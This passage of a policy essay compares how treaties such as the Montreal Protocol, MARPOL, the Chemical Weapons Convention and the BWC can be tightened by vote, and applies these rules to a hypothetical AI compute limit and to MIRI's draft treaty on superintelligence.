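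The CCW's 1996 rules on landmines support this argument, because they still bind several major powers that rejected the later ban. A weak first agreement does more harm if it replaces a stronger one that governments could have reached. The states that blocked the cluster munitions protocol in 2011 were protecting an existing ban, but supporters of AI red lines have no comparable agreement to protect. Their main risk is delay, since governments might treat a modest agreement as a reason to stop negotiating for several years, as many did after the CCW's 2023 mandate.

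Norms can also influence governments without inspections. Finke expects that protecting its reputation would be a state's main reason to obey an AI agreement, unless members can shut down each other's hardware. Nuclear testing has nearly ended under a treaty that is still not in force, which supports this view, but a country that tests can expect the treaty's monitoring stations to detect it. The BWC had no such system, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it.

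Norms are therefore more likely to work for AI uses that outsiders can see. Users and journalists may notice a chatbot posing as a human, and citizens may discover a surveillance system. A company that lets AI improve its own successor inside a private data centre would be much harder to catch. The campaign's organisers now concentrate on this danger. They want an authority, rather than reputation, to prevent it by verifying compliance with the limit and enforcing it on systems that companies use internally as well as those they sell.

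Another reply is that governments need not wait for the leading states. The campaign cites the bans on landmines and nuclear weapons as evidence that smaller countries can write binding treaties without the largest powers. The countries that signed the September statement could require foreign companies to pass common safety tests before selling models in their markets. A company selling there would have to comply even if its own government stayed out. This gives AI treaty supporters leverage that opponents of cluster munitions mostly lacked.

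AI middle powers would have to change their own laws first. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that their national rules mostly restrict how people use AI, whereas the international debate on red lines is largely about what models can do. Rules for products on the market also would not cover a model that a company never sells.

The campaign can also answer that the warning does not apply to the kind of treaty it proposes, which would include verification and an independent body from the start, so members would not have to add them later. The campaign lists the BWC among its precedents, and the convention does show that hostile governments can agree on a ban, but it has neither verification nor an independent body. If supporters got both into a first AI agreement, the power to block changes would help them, because a state that later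 regretted the inspections would need the others' consent to remove them, though it could still leave the treaty. Finke expects governments to insist on a right to withdraw and suggests four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have needed for a major new data centre.

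## Which decision rules would let an AI agreement be tightened later?

Some treaties let a large majority tighten a limit and bind the members that voted against the change. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Chemical Weapons Convention both allow this, and the United States, China and Russia belong to both. One of the most detailed drafts of an AI treaty instead gives the United States and China a veto over almost every lasting change, probably because either country might refuse to join a treaty that could later bind it against its will.

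### Adjusting a limit by vote

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits how much each member may produce and consume of certain chemicals, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. Under Article 2(9), members can change these limits through "adjustments" without amending the treaty. They can adjust the "scope, amount and timing" of the reductions and the figures for how much damage each chemical does to the ozone layer, but they need an amendment to add a new chemical.

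The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before members meet to decide on it. Members must first seek consensus, but "as a last resort" a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment, according to the text reproduced by Japan's economy ministry, METI. Originally, that majority also had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals. In 1990, members replaced this condition with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries with special terms under the Protocol and among all other members, according to the amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme.

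Under the Montreal Protocol, an adjustment "shall be binding on all Parties" and normally takes effect six months after members receive notice, according to the clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. In Copenhagen in 1992, members adopted adjustments that bound everyone and dealt with other changes through a separate amendment, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

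A member that loses the vote can leave the Protocol on a year's notice, once the first CFC limits have applied to it for four years. Since an adjustment takes effect after six months, that member would have to comply for a while before it could leave. Members appear to have adopted all their adjustments by consensus so far, so no one has seen how a large member would behave after being outvoted.

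### Counting silence as consent

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, developed a different method for amending shipping treaties because the old one was too slow. Under the old method, an amendment took effect only after a set share of members, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted it. Members adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*. i-law's *1971 (Tanks) Amendments to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution* (1971) still lists a 1971 amendment on oil tanks as not in force.

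Under "tacit acceptance", governments that say nothing count as accepting. The 1974 safety convention treats an amendment to most of its technical annexes as accepted after a fixed period, normally two years, unless objections come from more than a third of the members or from members with at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

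*Article 16 Amendments* sets out similar thresholds for MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships. Two-thirds of the members voting must first adopt an amendment. A government can then declare that it does not accept the amendment and remain a member under its old obligations, though other countries may still apply the new rule to its ships in their ports. A government can also leave MARPOL on a year's notice after five years of membership.

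This works well for routine changes, but members have struggled to use it for the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions from ships through a fuel standard and a price on emissions. In April 2025 members approved the draft by 63 votes to 16. When they met in October to adopt it, some governments proposed returning to formal acceptance, which would have left the start date uncertain. Members nearly voted on this proposal, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) by BIMCO, a shipowners' association. Then Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn, and members voted 57 to 49 to wait a year, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*.

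They met again in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and still did not adopt the framework. They approved a weaker outline as the basis for further talks in April, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez's explanation that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate putting the rules into practice later. Tacit acceptance could not help, because it begins only after members have adopted an amendment. Governments had the right to vote but were unwilling to use it, as with the BWC's unused voting rule.

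### Changing an annex

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a hard route for changing its main text and an easier one for its annexes. An amendment to the main text needs the support of a majority of all members "with no State Party casting a negative vote", and then ratification by every state that voted for it. The easier route, in paragraphs 4 and 5 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, covers "matters of an administrative or technical nature" and every change to the lists of chemicals. It has four steps:

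1. The director-general evaluates the proposal within 60 days, and the Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving it.
2. If the council recommends the change, members have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the change passes.
3. A single objection sends the proposal to the next conference of all members. If the conference cannot reach consensus, it waits 24 hours and decides by two-thirds of those voting.
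4. The change takes effect "for all States Parties", normally 180 days after they receive notice of its approval.

One state can therefore delay a change but not block it. Russia delayed the Novichok listing. Sanders-Zakre's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* reports that Russia called the Western proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view". The new lists took effect 20 months after the first proposal.

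The updated lists were soon incomplete. Kelle notes that the nerve agent used on Alexei Navalny in August 2020 combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not itself listed.

A member can leave on 90 days' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Because an annex change normally takes effect after 180 days, an outvoted state that acted quickly could leave the treaty before it had to comply.

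### Amendments only for those that accept them

An amendment to the BWC can change any part of the treaty, but it needs acceptance by a majority of members and binds only those that accept it. A member that objects therefore has little reason to leave, although it may do so on three months' notice. The Montreal Protocol uses a similar method to add new chemicals, so its members can refuse limits on a chemical that isn't yet listed. Once a chemical is on the list, however, a vote can bind members to cut it.

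### The same AI limit under four rules

Suppose an AI treaty has 100 members and bans training any model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Several members propose lowering the limit to 10^25. Seventy members, including China, vote in favour, 20, including the United States, vote against, and ten abstain. Two-thirds of the 90 votes cast is 60, so the proposal has enough support under any rule that requires only a two-thirds vote. Suppose also that the treaty measures a country's weight by its AI computing capacity, as shipping treaties measure it by tonnage, and that the United States has 60% of the total capacity.

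| Rule | Does the proposal pass? | Limit for the United States | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | Yes, if both groups of members also have majorities in favour | 10^25 | About a year from the proposal |
| Tacit acceptance | No, because the United States has over half the capacity | 10^26 | Does not take effect |
| Chemical weapons annex change | Yes, by a conference vote after the United States objects | 10^25 | A year or more from the proposal |
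| Amendment for those that accept | Yes, once 51 members accept it | 10^26 | No deadline |

Under tacit acceptance, the result depends on the American share. If it were 40% and no other large country objected, the new limit would take effect for everyone except the United States and any other states that had opted out, which would keep the old limit.

The outcome of a Montreal adjustment depends on how the treaty groups its members. If the ten members with the most advanced AI industries formed one group and all of them voted, supporters would need six votes, so the United States could block the change with four allies. If the group contained only the United States and China, either could block the change alone. Under the original 1987 rule on consumption, the United States could also have blocked the change by itself.

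Even the binding rules may be too slow. The earlier example of a computing limit assumed that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a one-year delay would cancel a factor of three of the tenfold reduction. A 20-month delay, as in the Novichok case, would cancel a factor of about six, leaving the new limit only about 1.6 times as strict as the old one was when members proposed the change.

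### What AI treaty drafts say

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has published two versions of a treaty to prevent superintelligence. The later one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training above 10^24 operations and put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members.

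Article III requires "consensus among members" for all the council's proactive decisions, and under Article XIV, amendments "become effective upon consensus of the Executive Council". Other countries could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. The United States and China could thus impose new duties on every other member and block any that a majority wanted to impose on them.

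A technical body would manage the computing limits, subject to a veto by either China or the United States. If waiting would create a security risk, its director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would last only thirty days without the council's approval. This is much faster than any of the four existing procedures, but either country could reverse a change by not approving it. If the director-general lowered the limit from 10^24 to 10^23, for example, it would return to 10^24 after thirty days.

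As the draft's commentary argues, consensus makes the agreement "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds", but equally resilient to pressure to tighten them. The commentary also cites the BWC as a treaty that members strengthen through confidence-building measures at review conferences. The BWC is a poor precedent for binding limits, because those measures are still voluntary forty years after members agreed on them.

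An earlier version of the treaty appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its Article XIV let the secretariat change definitions and methods "with a majority vote from the Executive Council". All members had to accept amendments to the main text, although an amendment recommended by the council would pass if no member rejected it within 90 days. These rules were closer to those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The later version makes technical changes harder to adopt if the United States or China objects, but it removes every other country's power to block an amendment.

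Both versions require a year's notice of withdrawal. Under the later one, a departing state must also give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and other members could still use force to stop it from developing superintelligence. A right to leave on these terms would do little to reassure a government worried about future votes. The draft has no article on how many countries must ratify it before it takes effect. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* presents the text as an illustration and acknowledges that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law".

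Governments have already negotiated one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which does not limit how capable AI systems may become. It needs only five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, to enter into force, but every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect. A state can leave on about three months' notice. An agreement on AI red lines with these rules would be easy to start but very hard to tighten, because any party could block an amendment.

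### Would the leading states accept a binding vote?

The main objection to majority rule is that it could keep out the countries whose participation matters most. The shipping talks support this objection. In October 2025, S&P Global reported, President Trump said of the Net-Zero Framework that the United States "will not adhere to it in any way, shape, or form". If the American government rejects a fuel rule so firmly, it would probably be at least as reluctant to let other countries vote on limits for its AI companies.

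Outvoted governments may also deny that a decision is legitimate, as Russia did after the 2018 vote on identifying who was behind chemical attacks. The decision received 82 votes, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. Russia complained that the other 111 of the 193 members had not supported it (Orakhelashvili 2020). A two-thirds majority can be less than half the membership because the rule counts only members present and voting.

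But all three powers joined treaties that can bind them by vote, so such a clause does not always keep them out. They probably accepted it because votes could make only limited changes. Under the Montreal Protocol, a vote can cut only chemicals the treaty already covers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a change to the lists of chemicals extends inspections but not the ban itself. A vote to lower an AI computing limit could do far more damage to a country's industry and armed forces, and governments would find it harder to predict how far later votes might go.

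Whether a binding vote is worth the risk of a leading state staying out depends partly on how good the first terms are. Suppose a treaty is worth 1 if its terms never change, 3 if members later tighten it, and 0 if a leading state stays out. Suppose also that under consensus, that state has an 80% chance of joining, and members then have a 10% chance of tightening the terms. The treaty's expected value is 0.8 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3) = 0.96. If a binding vote raises the chance of tightening to 60%, the expected value once the state has joined is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. The binding vote is then the better choice if the state's chance of joining is above 0.96 / 2.2, or about 44%.

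If the first terms were already worth 2.5, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 73%. These numbers are invented, but they show why supporters should be more willing to risk a refusal when the first terms are weak or will soon be out of date. When the first terms are strong, supporters lose more if a leading state stays away.

### How to make a binding rule more acceptable

Weighted majorities are one way to reassure the leading states. But only two countries, the United States and China, lead in AI, so a weighting strong enough to protect each of them would give each a veto. Requiring a separate majority among ten or so countries with large AI industries would protect them more than an ordinary vote, but each would need allies to block a change.

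Drafters could also restrict what a vote can change. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes its rules on challenge inspections, which a member can request at a suspected site, from its easier amendment procedure. An AI treaty could let a majority lower the computing limit by no more than a factor of three each year. Governments would then know before joining that a limit of 10^26 could fall no lower than about 4 × 10^23 after five years. If methods improved at the assumed rate, lowering the limit by that much would be just enough to keep the original level of protection.

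Such restrictions can cause disputes. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that several delegations in the shipping talks argue that any mandatory payments fall outside the MARPOL annex that members want to amend. BIMCO says IMO's lawyers had advised that members could use MARPOL for this purpose. A country that opposed a lower computing limit could similarly argue that the change was political, not technical.

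An expiry date can help supporters or opponents of stricter terms, depending on what replaces the expired ones. If a limit of 10^26 lapsed after three years and nothing replaced it, a reluctant state could wait for it to end. The treaty could instead lower the limit to 10^25 after three years unless all members agreed to keep it higher. The reluctant state would then need every other member's consent to avoid the tightening, so the consensus rule would favour stricter terms. That state might be hard to persuade to join, because it would have to accept the lower limit in advance, but it would not be exposed to unknown future votes.

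Agreeing on verification at the start would make later changes simpler. When members added Novichoks to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, inspectors already had a system for checking declared sites and the right to enter them. If inspectors could measure how much computing developers used, members could lower an AI limit without negotiating new access to data centres. This would do little to persuade a government that objected to inspections, since it would have to accept them before joining.

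Finally, a treaty could give outvoted members a right to leave quickly. A clause in the IMO's founding convention, reproduced in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, lets a member withdraw because of an amendment on the day it takes effect, provided the member gives notice within the first 60 days of a 12-month waiting period. A similar right might persuade the United States or China to accept majority votes on AI, because neither would have to obey a limit it had opposed. But if either country used it, the remaining members would have to decide whether to keep the stricter limit while one of the two leading AI powers was no longer bound by any of the treaty.
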